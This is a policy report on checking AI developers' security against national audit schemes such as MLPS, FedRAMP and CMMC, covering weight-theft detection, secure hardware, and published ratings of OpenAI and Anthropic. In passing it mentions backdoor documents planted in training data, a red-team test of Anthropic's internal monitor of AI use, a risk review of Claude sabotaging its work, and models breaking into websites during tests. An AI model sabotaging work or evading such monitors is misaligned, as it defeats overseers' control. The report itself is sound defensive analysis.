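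The measured limit was a little higher, because a practical test also has to tolerate some honest tokens that look very odd. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief who wanted to stay hidden could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to carry stolen data, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. At a terabyte of traffic a day, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to steal instead of about one. Capping traffic at roughly half a megabit a second would slow the theft as much, but it would shut out almost all the customers.

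The figure is an upper limit on what a hidden thief could send, and a real thief would probably send less. Checking is also fairly fast, because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, several times faster than generating it. The older approach of proving each step cryptographically takes hundreds or thousands of seconds per token.

But the scheme could produce many false alarms. The paper gives the rate as 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its introduction. If that is the rate per token, a legitimate 500-token answer would trigger an alarm about one time in 20 at 0.01 per cent and almost every time at 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues leave each security team to decide how many odd tokens from one user or machine justify an investigation.

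The method also assumes that the thief has no access to the verification server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get data out, such as encoding it in the timing of replies. The tested models are far smaller than frontier models, and a thief might find prompts that produce many more uncertain tokens.

### Hardware that does not exist yet

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. The computer's own operating system cannot read this part, which can also prove to outsiders what software it is running. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a good next step, though they disagreed about a great deal else.

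RAND would accept confidential computing only if the chip's protected area generates the decryption key itself and never releases it. The protected area must run only approved code, and that code must output nothing except the model's answers. The area must also resist attackers with physical access to the chip, which 2024 graphics processors could not do.

The newer chips still fall short. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely partly on protections in the host computer's main processor to keep the host out, and that Nvidia does not claim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get the weights out. The drafters mention a research design called Ascend-CC, which does not rely on the main processor for protection and checks the order of operations. Developers could instead limit a chip to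 a few large operations verified in advance, which would not need the chipmaker's cooperation but would be more complicated to build.

For models that serve the public at SL5, RAND proposed a stronger measure, based on the tamper-proof modules that guard the most important encryption keys on the internet. The weights would never leave the module, which would only answer requests and accept limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no working version in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts still ranked it eighth among the most important tasks for the field in 2026, with confidential computing fourth.

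Developers cannot order such hardware at short notice, because chipmakers must design in the security features before manufacturing starts. Nevo lists hardware first among the needs of a national programme to reach SL5. The SL5 team is building mock data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers.

### Which national controls carry over

A developer at any of RAND's levels needs most of what the national schemes require. Secure logins, timely software updates, logging, staff training and incident response stop ordinary attackers, and RAND's experts thought the advanced measures depended on them. This is why RAND could include NIST SP 800-171 and FedRAMP High in its lists.

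The NIST catalogue includes two-person approval for sensitive actions and hardware-enforced separation between parts of a system, but neither is in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline. The SL5 draft requires both, while a federal agency's High system can pass without them. A regulator for AI developers could therefore use the existing catalogue, select different controls from it, and set its own values for the numbers the catalogue leaves blank.

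Some national controls suit office systems better than training clusters. RAND's SL3 requires production systems to install critical security updates within seven days. Thousands of machines in a cluster work on a single calculation, so restarting some can interrupt them all. The developer can save its progress and resume, so the rule is disruptive but workable. Checking software before use is harder. SL4 allows only programs that have passed a thorough security review, and RAND thought that popular machine learning platforms would fail because they rely on so much other software. The developer would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

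Other controls need a broader definition. Every national baseline requires protection against malicious code, which normally means viruses and similar programs. Antivirus software will not find a document planted in the training data to give a model a hidden flaw, because the document is not a program. The SL5 draft counts such documents as malicious code, but developers still need a detector that works.

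China has adapted its baseline to new technology before. In 2019 an assessors' alliance proposed a draft baseline for big data, *信息安全技术 网络安全等级保护大数据基本要求*, with requirements for Levels 1 to 4. A research institute of the police ministry drafted it with companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. There seems to be no published equivalent for AI systems. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026) reports that experts at an MLPS technical conference in Chengdu in January 2026 discussed the risks of generative AI, including flaws in the computing platforms that models run on.

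Two recent Chinese documents come close to filling the gap, but neither does. In July 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft method for grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026). The draft covers how companies use AI, not how developers protect their weights. A district association in Guangzhou has issued *人工智能教育平台安全可信建设规范* (2026), a standard for AI platforms in the city's schools and colleges. It names AI models among the assets to protect and cites the general MLPS baseline.

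American officials are also still adapting their guidance. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. For now, a Chinese developer that placed its weight store at Level 3 would apply the general requirements, and probably the cloud extension, including the rule that it keep a live copy at another site.

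## How national schemes check compliance

A baseline protects a system only if the owner follows it, so every national scheme needs a way to check compliance. China's MLPS and the American FedRAMP rely on private assessors hired and paid by the organisation they assess. The Pentagon long accepted its contractors' scores of their own compliance. Inspectors general, who work inside government but outside the agency's management, check US federal agencies.

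### An MLPS assessment from contract to report

Under China's 2007 rules, *信息安全等级保护管理办法*, the police supervise and inspect, but a network's owner chooses its own assessor. A city hospital with a Level 3 network, for example, must hire a company licensed by an assessment alliance linked to the police ministry. Public bodies usually invite competing bids. In late 2024, the Guangdong fire service (广东省消防救援总队) appointed a panel of three to judge bids for testing two of its platforms. Technical merit counted for 50 per cent of the marks, price for 30 and commercial standing for 20.

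The 2007 rules require a test every year at Level 3, every six months at Level 4, and at an interval that depends on the system's special needs at Level 5. According to Fitzsimmons, Level 2 systems also need an outside audit, but the rules set no interval for repeating it.

The assessor submits its paperwork to the district police, who approve the start. The assessment then has four stages, which the China Information Association describes in a draft guide for government cloud platforms, *政务云平台大规模云租户网络安全等级保护测评实施指南* (中国信息协会, 2025). First, the hospital fills in a survey of its system. The assessor uses the answers to write a plan for what to examine and where to connect its testing tools, and the hospital signs it. The testers then visit, and finally they write the report.

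During the visit, assessors interview staff, examine documents and settings, and test devices by making them perform an action and comparing the result with the expected one. China's securities regulator has published the steps for its industry in *证券期货业网络安全等级保护测评要求* (中国证券监督管理委员会, 2021), which follows the national assessment standard. For logins at Level 1, assessors check that users must log in, that each has a unique identity, that no account has an empty password, and that passwords are complex and change regularly. The system conforms to the requirement if it passes all four checks, does not conform if it fails all four, and partly conforms otherwise.

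The mark "partly" can cover very different faults. A system gets it whether one administrator account has no password or staff go too long without changing good passwords. Some marks depend on the client's word. To check that somebody tested a new Level 1 system for security before accepting it, the assessor only has to ask the person in charge and be told yes.

The checks become broader and more demanding at higher levels. The securities regulator's instructions take up 21 pages for Level 1, 90 for Level 3 and 96 for Level 4. The assessor also judges the system as a whole, because a strong control in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Fitzsimmons adds that licensed assessors work from very specific criteria that are not public, which makes it hard for an outsider to reproduce their judgements.

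Under the draft cloud guide, an initial round of testing produces a list of faults with suggested repairs, and the assessor returns later to check the hospital's repairs before reaching a verdict. Patients benefit because the hospital fixes real faults. But the verdict reflects the network just after those repairs. The initial list shows how the hospital had been running it for the rest of the year, and would probably be more informative to a regulator.

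The hospital then files the report with the police. Fitzsimmons says the police issue a final certificate at this point, but under the ministry's 2020 circular they certify the system's level much earlier, so practice may vary by place.

The draft guide, which applies to cloud platforms that host at least ten systems, lets assessors check the provider once and copy the findings into each tenant's report. The shared check covers all 15 of the general requirements that the guide lists for the network boundary of a Level 3 tenant. This avoids a lot of repetition, but a mistake in the shared check would appear in every tenant's report.

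### From a percentage to three verdicts

Until 2025 assessors scored each system out of 100, and a system needed at least 70 to pass. Under the report template they had used since 2019, a high-risk fault also led to a bad verdict, whatever the score.

If all the Level 3 requirements counted equally, a system could fail 66 of the 221 and still score 70, because each failure would lower the score by less than half a point. The real formula gave some requirements more weight, but an average is still a poor measure of whether an attacker can get in, because the attacker needs only one route. A hospital could score 92 with a default password on an internet-facing server and be much easier to break into than one that scored 72 because of poor training records and visitor logs.

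Document 1846, one of the police ministry's two 2025 letters on updating the grades, replaced the score with three verdicts: conforms (符合), basically conforms (基本符合) and does not conform (不符合). NSFOCUS reports that the new template also has an annex on major risks and what the owner has done about them, and requires more detail on the penetration test. The company sees this as a shift from meeting a standard to keeping up protection as threats change.

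The national assessment standards had defined the three verdicts years earlier. A system conforms if the testers find no faults. It basically conforms if it has faults but none that exposes it to high risk, and it does not conform if at least one fault does. Level 3 has more than 200 requirements, so very few systems at that level will be faultless, and almost all that pass will "basically conform". In practice, the verdict shows only whether a system has a high-risk fault, and the useful detail is in the annex.

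The change suggests that the ministry no longer believed a percentage measured security well. The regulator loses a crude way to track a system from year to year or compare one hospital with another. The new verdict also depends more on a single judgement by a company that the owner pays. An assessor that wanted to help a client with a score of 68 had to find two more points among hundreds of marks, but now it only has to understate the seriousness of one fault. The annex gives some protection against this if the police read it, because the assessor must put its reasoning in writing.

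### How the assessors work

Northern Laboratory (北方实验室), a testing company in Shenyang, has disclosed an unusual amount about its business because it applied to list on the Beijing Stock Exchange. It answered the exchange's second round of questions in January 2026. MLPS testing is a large part of its work. In 2024 it issued 1,395 reports on Level 3 systems and 604 on Level 2 systems.

The average price of its reports, including some separate risk assessments, fell by a quarter between 2022 and the first half of 2025. Its gross margin on all testing work rose slightly, from about 68 to 70 per cent. If MLPS reports were typical of that work, the cost of producing each one fell by about 30 per cent. The company credits better tools and more standardised procedures. That may be the whole explanation, but spending fewer hours on each system would produce the same figures.

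Price does not decide every contract. In a 2022 competition for a contract to test systems on a government cloud, Northern Laboratory won with a bid two-thirds higher than the lowest. In another that year, four bids were within about 1 per cent of each other, probably because the bidders used the same industry fee guide and price ceiling.

The exchange's sharpest questions were about outsourcing. The rules forbid assessors to subcontract assessments. Between 2022 and mid-2025, Northern Laboratory bought in technical work on 139 of its 2,243 assessment projects, or about 6 per cent. The share was highest in 2022, at 11 per cent, when pandemic restrictions made it hard to move staff between regions. Most of the suppliers had no assessor's licence. Only four of the 23 largest purchases, as listed by the company, went to licensed firms.

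Northern Laboratory replied that outside workers only list equipment, collect network diagrams and gather the client's written policies, and that its own certified staff do the testing. Its lawyers and its sponsoring broker agreed that this was not subcontracting. Two rival assessors have described similar arrangements, although the industry has no agreed definition of auxiliary work.

The defence is reasonable but limited, because assessors choose what to test from this material. If a contractor's list leaves out a forgotten server, nobody will test it, and attackers often get in through forgotten servers. At Jingyuan (竞远安全), one of the rivals, outside workers also help clients grade their systems and set their boundaries. The assessor must then judge whether a grade is right when its own contractor helped choose it.

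Preparation can also make up most of the work. In 2024, a supplier accounted for 75 per cent of Northern Laboratory's costs on a contract to assess China Unicom's Liaoning branch, though for less than a quarter of what the client paid. Northern Laboratory explained that the job involved many departments in 14 cities.

An assessor may also want other business from the client. Northern Laboratory tested systems for a police bureau near Shenyang in 2022 and 2023, and in the first half of 2025 it earned money from the same bureau for maintaining the bureau's systems and running their security. The two jobs may not have overlapped, but a company that hopes to win a maintenance contract has a reason to be lenient when it tests. Clients can also change assessors easily. About 70 per cent of Northern Laboratory's MLPS revenue in 2024 came from first-time tests, even though Level 3 owners must test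 every year. Growth explains some of that, and clients changing assessors may explain some too.

The police ministry's MLPS office can order an assessor to correct its conduct if it subcontracts work or competes maliciously, and in serious cases can suspend it and publicise the suspension. Northern Laboratory reported no such penalty. Other firms have lost their licences, and Fitzsimmons advises owners to check the official list before signing a contract. Even so, an assessor is more likely to lose a client for being strict than to lose its licence for being lenient.

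### FedRAMP and continuous monitoring

Like the Chinese hospital, a cloud company that wants to sell to American agencies hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service against its baseline and tries to break in. But a federal official has to sign the authorisation, and the FedRAMP office reviews the evidence. The official's agency will suffer if the service is insecure, so the official has more reason to read the report critically than a Chinese police officer who receives hundreds of them. This advantage shrinks once other agencies rely on the same authorisation, because they have less reason to look closely.

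FedRAMP also tries to keep its assessments current. Under its older rules, providers scan their systems every month, report the results and keep a list of unfixed flaws. They have 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. An assessor retests part of the baseline every year. The monthly reports give a much more recent picture than a yearly report would, although 30 days is a long time when attackers already know about a flaw.

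The original FedRAMP process produced very long documents. In March 2025 the government announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, starting with pilots for Low-impact services. Providers now show that they meet a shorter list of security goals, using automated checks that run repeatedly where possible, instead of describing in prose how they meet each control. They also no longer need an agency sponsor. Independent assessors review the checks, including whether they measure the right things.

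Automated checks can find an unencrypted disk within hours of its creation, which a yearly visit could not do. They work less well for things software cannot detect, such as whether a help desk would reset a password for a convincing caller. Because the provider writes or buys the software that produces the evidence, a dishonest provider could leave machines out of the check, much as a careless contractor can leave a server off a Chinese equipment list. Under either scheme, the assessor's most valuable job may be to find systems that nobody reported.

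### Self-reported and verified scores under CMMC

Before CMMC, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they met the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. From November 2020, contractors also had to report a score. The score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, to a minimum of −203.

The best-documented gap between a reported score and a verified one comes from a settlement that the US Justice Department announced in March 2025. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, which is 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023. Prosecutors separately alleged that Georgia Tech, a university with defence research contracts, had reported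 a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. The university settled without admitting liability.

These cases show how wrong a score can be, but prosecutors chose them because they were bad, so they don't show the typical error. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87 per cent had scores below 70, which suggests that poor scores, at least, were common. Merrill Research carried out the survey for CyberSheath, a security firm that sells compliance services and benefits from alarming results.

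CMMC allows self-assessment mostly for less sensitive information. Contractors at Level 1 check themselves against 15 requirements every year. Most at Level 2 need a three-year certificate from an accredited assessor, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the contractor still complies. Defense Department staff assess contractors at Level 3. In its 2024 rule, the department expected about 139,000 organisations to need Level 1, 77,000 to need an outside certificate at Level 2, 4,000 to be able to assess themselves at Level 2, and 1,500 to need Level 3.

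Like the Chinese assessors, the private assessors interview, examine and test. The contractor pays them, but they may not assess a company they helped prepare in the previous three years, which would rule out some of the arrangements described above. A contractor can pass provisionally with 88 points out of 110 if it fixes the rest within 180 days, but it cannot postpone most of the requirements that carry extra weight. This addresses the main fault of China's old score, which let good paperwork make up for a missing critical control.

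Level 2 does not require anybody to try to break in, whereas Level 3 contractors must run penetration tests every year.

### Inspector-general reviews under FISMA

Federal agencies authorise their own systems, so FISMA also requires a yearly independent evaluation by each agency's inspector general. The inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, and can hire outside auditors. The head of the security programme cannot replace an inspector general who is too critical.

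Inspectors general rate each part of an agency's security programme on a five-step scale, from ad hoc to optimised, and normally call the programme effective if it reaches the fourth step. For the 2020 fiscal year, they found effective programmes at only seven of the 23 large civilian agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

However, the reviewers look at a sample of systems and mostly at how well the agency manages security. They cannot withdraw a system's authorisation, so an agency can fall short year after year and keep its systems running. In addition, NIST's own baselines require penetration testing only for High-impact systems.

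### Tests by real attack

In 2023 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sent a team to attack another civilian agency without warning. The team got in through an unpatched web server with a known flaw and moved further into the network over the following months. CISA reported in July 2024 that the agency did not detect the intrusion for about five months. A paper audit might have found the unpatched server, but it probably would not have shown how long an intruder could go unnoticed.

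China tests far more organisations in this way. Since 2016 the police ministry has run attack-and-defence exercises, which Chinese security staff call *huwang* (护网, "protecting the network"). For two or three weeks, teams from security companies and research institutes attack the live systems of government bodies and large companies. Attackers earn points for taking over systems, and defenders lose points when this happens but can win some back by detecting or tracing an attack.

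The Level 3 penetration test is much more limited than an exercise, because the assessor works from a plan that the client has signed. Exercise teams choose their own route and can send phishing emails to staff or break in through a supplier, so they can find a server that was missing from the equipment list.

The exercises are also flawed because owners know roughly when the attacks will come, and some respond by working around the clock or taking exposed systems offline. The results therefore show how well an organisation defends itself at its best, whereas CISA's team saw its target in an ordinary month. The attackers are small teams with a few weeks to work, which roughly corresponds to RAND's OC2 or the lower end of OC3. An organisation that survives an exercise has reason to be confident against ordinary criminals, but not against a foreign intelligence service that can spend a year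 on an attack.

### What makes an audit informative

The schemes differ most in who pays, who can turn the client down, and whether anybody tries to break in:

| Check | Tester | Who pays the tester | Who accepts the result | Attempted break-in | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPS Level 3 | Licensed company | Owner | Police | Yes | One year |
| FedRAMP, older rules | Accredited company | Cloud provider | Federal agency and FedRAMP | Yes | One year, with monthly scans |
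| CMMC Level 1 | The contractor itself | Contractor | Defense Department, on the contractor's word | No | One year |
| CMMC Level 2, certified | Accredited company | Contractor | The assessor | Not required | Three years |
| CMMC Level 3 | Defense Department staff | Government | Defense Department | By the contractor, every year | Three years |
| FISMA inspector-general review | Inspector general or hired auditor | Government | Congress and the White House budget office | Sometimes | One year |

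A pass is good evidence of security only if insecure systems fail much more often than secure ones. Suppose a competent criminal group could breach half the systems in an industry. If an assessment passes all the secure systems and 90 per cent of the insecure ones, the chance that a passing system is secure rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If it passes just 20 per cent of the insecure ones, the chance rises to 83 per cent. A regulator can estimate this chance by attacking a random sample of systems that recently passed. China is well placed to do this because the same ministry runs the assessments and the attack exercises, but it does not publish a comparison of their results.

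Assessments are less reliable when the client pays the assessor, but a regulator could reduce this problem. It could collect the fee from the owner and assign the assessor itself, or send its own staff to retest some systems and suspend assessors whose results prove wrong. CMMC Level 3 avoids the problem by using government staff, which is practical for 1,500 organisations and would be easier for a handful of frontier developers.

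The result also starts to go out of date as soon as the testers leave. Suppose that each month there is a 3 per cent chance that a new flaw, a careless change or a departing employee opens a serious hole that nobody notices until the next assessment. The chance of at least one such hole is 31 per cent after a year and 67 per cent after three years, the life of a CMMC certificate. Monthly scans catch some of these holes, but they are worst at catching the ones that matter most against a skilled attacker, such as a flaw that scanners cannot yet detect or an employee who has secretly begun working for someone else.

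## How the security of AI developers is checked

Licensed assessors test the systems of Chinese hospitals and American defence contractors, but there is no equivalent for the model weights of frontier AI developers. These developers report on their own security, obtain the same security certifications as other software companies, hire testers, and let a few outsiders see some of their internal operations. In December 2026 a newspaper reported security ratings for two leading developers, one of which disputed the reviewers' method.

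### Certificates, testers and partial views

Business customers usually ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it after examining the security controls the company has described, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security, including whether it assesses its risks and gives named people responsibility for them. An accredited firm audits the company every year, and the certificate lasts three years. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise to customers that they have both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate.

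The company chooses which parts of its business a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate covers. A certificate for the service that customers use can leave out the cluster where researchers train the next model. Neither standard has levels like RAND's or specifies an attacker to defend against. If a company promises to review staff access every quarter and does so, the SOC 2 auditor will record that the control worked, even if 2,000 people can copy the weights.

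Hired testers check a developer's security by trying to break in. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to have outside specialists simulate sophisticated attacks, including ones by a dishonest employee or through a compromised software supplier. But the company picks the testers, agrees on the targets with them and decides who reads the findings, and outsiders rarely learn that a test took place.

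Some independent bodies publish their findings, but they mostly study the models rather than the developers' security. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit METR among the organisations that evaluate its models. They look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which they can do without seeing how the company protects the model weights.

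METR has sometimes examined developers more closely. In February and March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own internal AI use, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Since one person found these in only three weeks, a few more outsiders with similar access could probably find many weaknesses elsewhere.

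Politicians can also question developers, but they may not get full answers. After Anthropic's models broke into real websites during tests, a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar said the company had not fully answered earlier questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

| Check | Who does it | What they see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The developer | Whatever its staff noticed or logged | An edited version |
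| SOC 2 | Accounting firm, paid by the developer | Controls the developer describes, within limits it sets | That a report exists |
| ISO 27001 | Certification firm, paid by the developer | How the developer manages security, within limits it sets | That the developer has a certificate |
| Attack test | Security firm, paid by the developer | The systems named in the contract | Usually nothing |
| Model evaluation | Government institutes and non-profits | The model, and occasionally internal systems | Often a summary of results |

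### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what they would need against a state like China.

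*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger thought their spending on security did not match their warnings about risk. Rosen proposed isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less staff access, all of which would slow research.

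The story was more worrying because two days earlier the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption. A thief inside one of these companies might therefore find such discoveries as well as model weights.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its questions. The reviews do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot examine how the reviewers reached the ratings.

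Outsiders can misjudge a company's security. RAND's SL3 list, for example, limits how many people may copy the weights and how much data may leave certain servers, and an outsider can learn those numbers only from staff or documents. An outsider may rate a company too low by missing good defences it keeps quiet about, or too high by missing a forgotten server or a shared administrator password.

Reviewers can also place a company on RAND's scale in two ways. They can judge whether it would stop an OC3 attacker, which is how RAND defines SL3, or count how many of RAND's SL3 measures it has in place. A developer with 90 per cent of the measures might be "just below" SL3 by the count but far below it by the definition if the missing measures include the limit on who can copy the weights. It isn't clear from the press accounts which method the reviewers used.

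A company at SL3 can keep out criminals, but a company below SL3 might still lose its weights to a crime syndicate, since syndicates are among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Some coverage nonetheless took the ratings to mean that both companies can keep out criminals.

### Anthropic's own statements

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covers February to July 2026 and includes an appendix on weight security. According to the report, the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, out of scope. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop those attackers.

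SL3 covers insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it protects against does not fully meet it. The reported rating is therefore close to what Anthropic had promised. It suggests that the company's policy required less than readers of its warnings might expect, not that the company broke the policy. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems could determine whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below, but would be unlikely to find it ready to defend against a foreign intelligence service.

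Anthropic's remark about its rivals is also an outsider's judgement, since Anthropic presumably has no more access to OpenAI's network than it says RAND had to Anthropic's. The remark is probably right. OpenAI has published less information that would help anyone check.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and a list of approved programs. Most would suit SL3, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. Details matter for a control such as the data limit, because a loose cap might delay a thief by a day or two and a tight one by months. Developers with either cap could truthfully report that they limit outgoing data.

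Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, and its models are improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. Its efforts to stop customers from misusing or copying its models also make theft more attractive, because they make it harder to get an unrestricted model in other ways.

Anthropic also grades its own progress. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to complete "a strong majority" of a private list of security improvements by July 2027. Another goal was to build a mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. In May the company moved the deadline from mid-May to the end of September and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it announced that it had "broadly achieved" the goal and planned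 to run models in isolated environments soon. It had spent most of the effort measuring lost productivity and had not concentrated on matching physical security.

This is more candid than most companies are, and the dates let readers see when a goal is delayed. But Anthropic both set the goal and decided how much of it had to be met.

Self-reports also leave out anything the developer didn't think to examine. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It had overlooked the platforms its data contractors used. A Chinese assessor working from an incomplete equipment list would make a similar mistake.

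Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) urged it to request one next time.

### Who approves a secure site

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks developers to build rooms to the standard for American intelligence facilities, but it differs from government practice in who approves them. A defence contractor that wants such a room needs a sponsoring agency. A government accrediting official reviews the construction plan before building starts, has the finished room inspected, and can withdraw approval later. The contractor's site security manager prepares the paperwork and runs the room day to day.

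Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own security chief or site manager accredits the site. That person works for the executives who want it open, and may also have approved its design and budget. The company could accept a door with poor soundproofing, or shielding slightly below the required 100 decibels, without an outsider's approval.

Federal agencies also authorise their own systems under FISMA, but an inspector general reviews their security. The SL5 signatory has no such independent reviewer, and accepts a risk that would fall mostly on people outside the company.

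The drafters may have had little choice, because American officials accredit these rooms to hold classified information, and private model weights are not normally classified. No agency seems to offer the service for a company's own secrets. If one did, it could probably use the draft's building rules almost unchanged. The developer would need to involve the accrediting official early, because mistakes in the walls are hard to fix after construction.

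### How this compares with national audits

The yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act would immediately face the problem of what standard to check developers against. RAND warned that its lists of security measures were not a compliance regime. Companies' own frameworks are often too vague for an auditor to find a violation, and an audit against them can only show whether the developer kept its own commitments.

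The SL5 draft builds on controls from NIST SP 800-53, and NIST publishes a companion guide that explains how to assess each of those controls through examination, interviews and testing. An assessor could use those procedures for the NIST controls and would need new ones only for the controls the draft adds. Some of the new procedures would be simple to write. For example, an assessor could check a hardware limit on outgoing data by trying to send more than the limit.

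Finding assessors would be harder. FedRAMP's accredited firms know cloud services, but few of their staff are likely to understand how a training cluster moves weights between thousands of chips. Most people who understand this work for the developers or their suppliers, so a strict version of CMMC's conflict-of-interest rule could exclude many of the best candidates.

The national schemes do not publish much evidence either. Chinese assessment reports go to the police, and FedRAMP restricts its detailed security files to people with a reason to see them. In both cases, somebody with authority over the system's owner can read the full version. At frontier developers, the person who can read it is usually an employee or director of the company.

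Companies have good reasons to keep security details from attackers, but those reasons do not apply to a small group of inspectors. Anthropic shares its complete roadmap with every full-time employee, so showing it to a dozen vetted officials would add very little to the risk of a leak.

### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the American proposal, would station federal examiners inside AI developers all year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does this at American power reactors, and bank regulators do it at the largest banks. An examiner on site could notice that an engineer had lifted a data limit to meet a deadline and never restored it, which a yearly visit would probably miss.

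When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Examiners at an AI company might have as little effect if they can only write reports.

Examiners would become targets for foreign spies, so they should have no access to the weights. They can do nearly all their work with settings, logs, access lists and the right to question staff. Regulators would also have to pay examiners enough to keep them, since the companies they inspect would be eager to hire them.

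Anthropic has committed to a private version, in which independent evaluators would work inside the company with more access than outsiders usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. Its roadmap does not specify whether they would examine weight security. Anthropic (2026) had already accepted in its June policy framework that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

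### Government attack teams

A government could also test AI developers' security by having its own hackers attack them. The Bank of England has supervised similar tests of banks since 2014 under a programme called CBEST, which uses private testers. They gather intelligence about who would attack a particular bank and how, then imitate those attackers against its live systems. Supervisors see the results, and the Bank publishes common weaknesses without naming anyone.

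Testers could try to steal a decoy instead of the real model weights, which would avoid creating another copy of a dangerous model. The operator would protect a file of random numbers, as large as the model, in the same way as the real weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a similar idea, using fake weights as traps for intruders.

Proving that a system meets a level this way would take many attempts. If a regulator applied RAND's cut-off, a 20 per cent chance of success for a single operation, to the whole theft, it would need to see 14 independent attempts in a row fail to be 95 per cent sure that a developer met it (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). At RAND's maximum budgets, those attempts would cost $14 million for OC3. For OC4 they would cost $140 million and need 1,400 people working for a year.

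No regulator will do that for every model, and the attempts would not be independent, because the developer would fix what each team found. It makes more sense to test the defences in stages. One team starts with a researcher's login and tries to reach the decoy, and another starts on a machine that already holds the decoy and tries to get it out. This costs much less and covers the insiders whom Anthropic leaves out of scope.

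Intelligence agencies know the most about what other states can do, but they might not want to use that knowledge in tests. If they attack a developer with a secret software flaw, the developer learns of the flaw and may have to report it to the software's maker. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which would reveal less. Even so, private assessors could check SL1 to SL3, where most attack methods are public, and leave SL4 and SL5 to officials with security clearances. CMMC divides its work in much the same way.

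### Confidential reports and public verdicts

Under this arrangement, an assessor writes a full report for the regulator and publishes only the result. Anthropic tried part of it in 2025, when METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. Anthropic let METR read the passages it withheld from the public, asked METR to comment on the redactions, and published the review with the report (Anthropic, 2025). A reviewer could likewise read the six hidden caveats in the August appendix and tell readers whether any of them undermines the control it belongs to.

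A verdict published alone could be disputed in the same way as the December ratings. Readers also need to know the date of the assessment, the systems covered, the attackers considered, how much access the assessor had and who paid. These details would not help a thief much, and if RAND's reviewers had published them, Anthropic's complaint about access would have been easy to judge.

Publishing a low rating shows criminals which company to try first, though foreign intelligence services can probably work that out for themselves. A regulator could give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to fix the worst faults before publishing the rating, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The period would have to be short, because a frontier developer may train and start using a new model during a longer one.

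## What compliance costs

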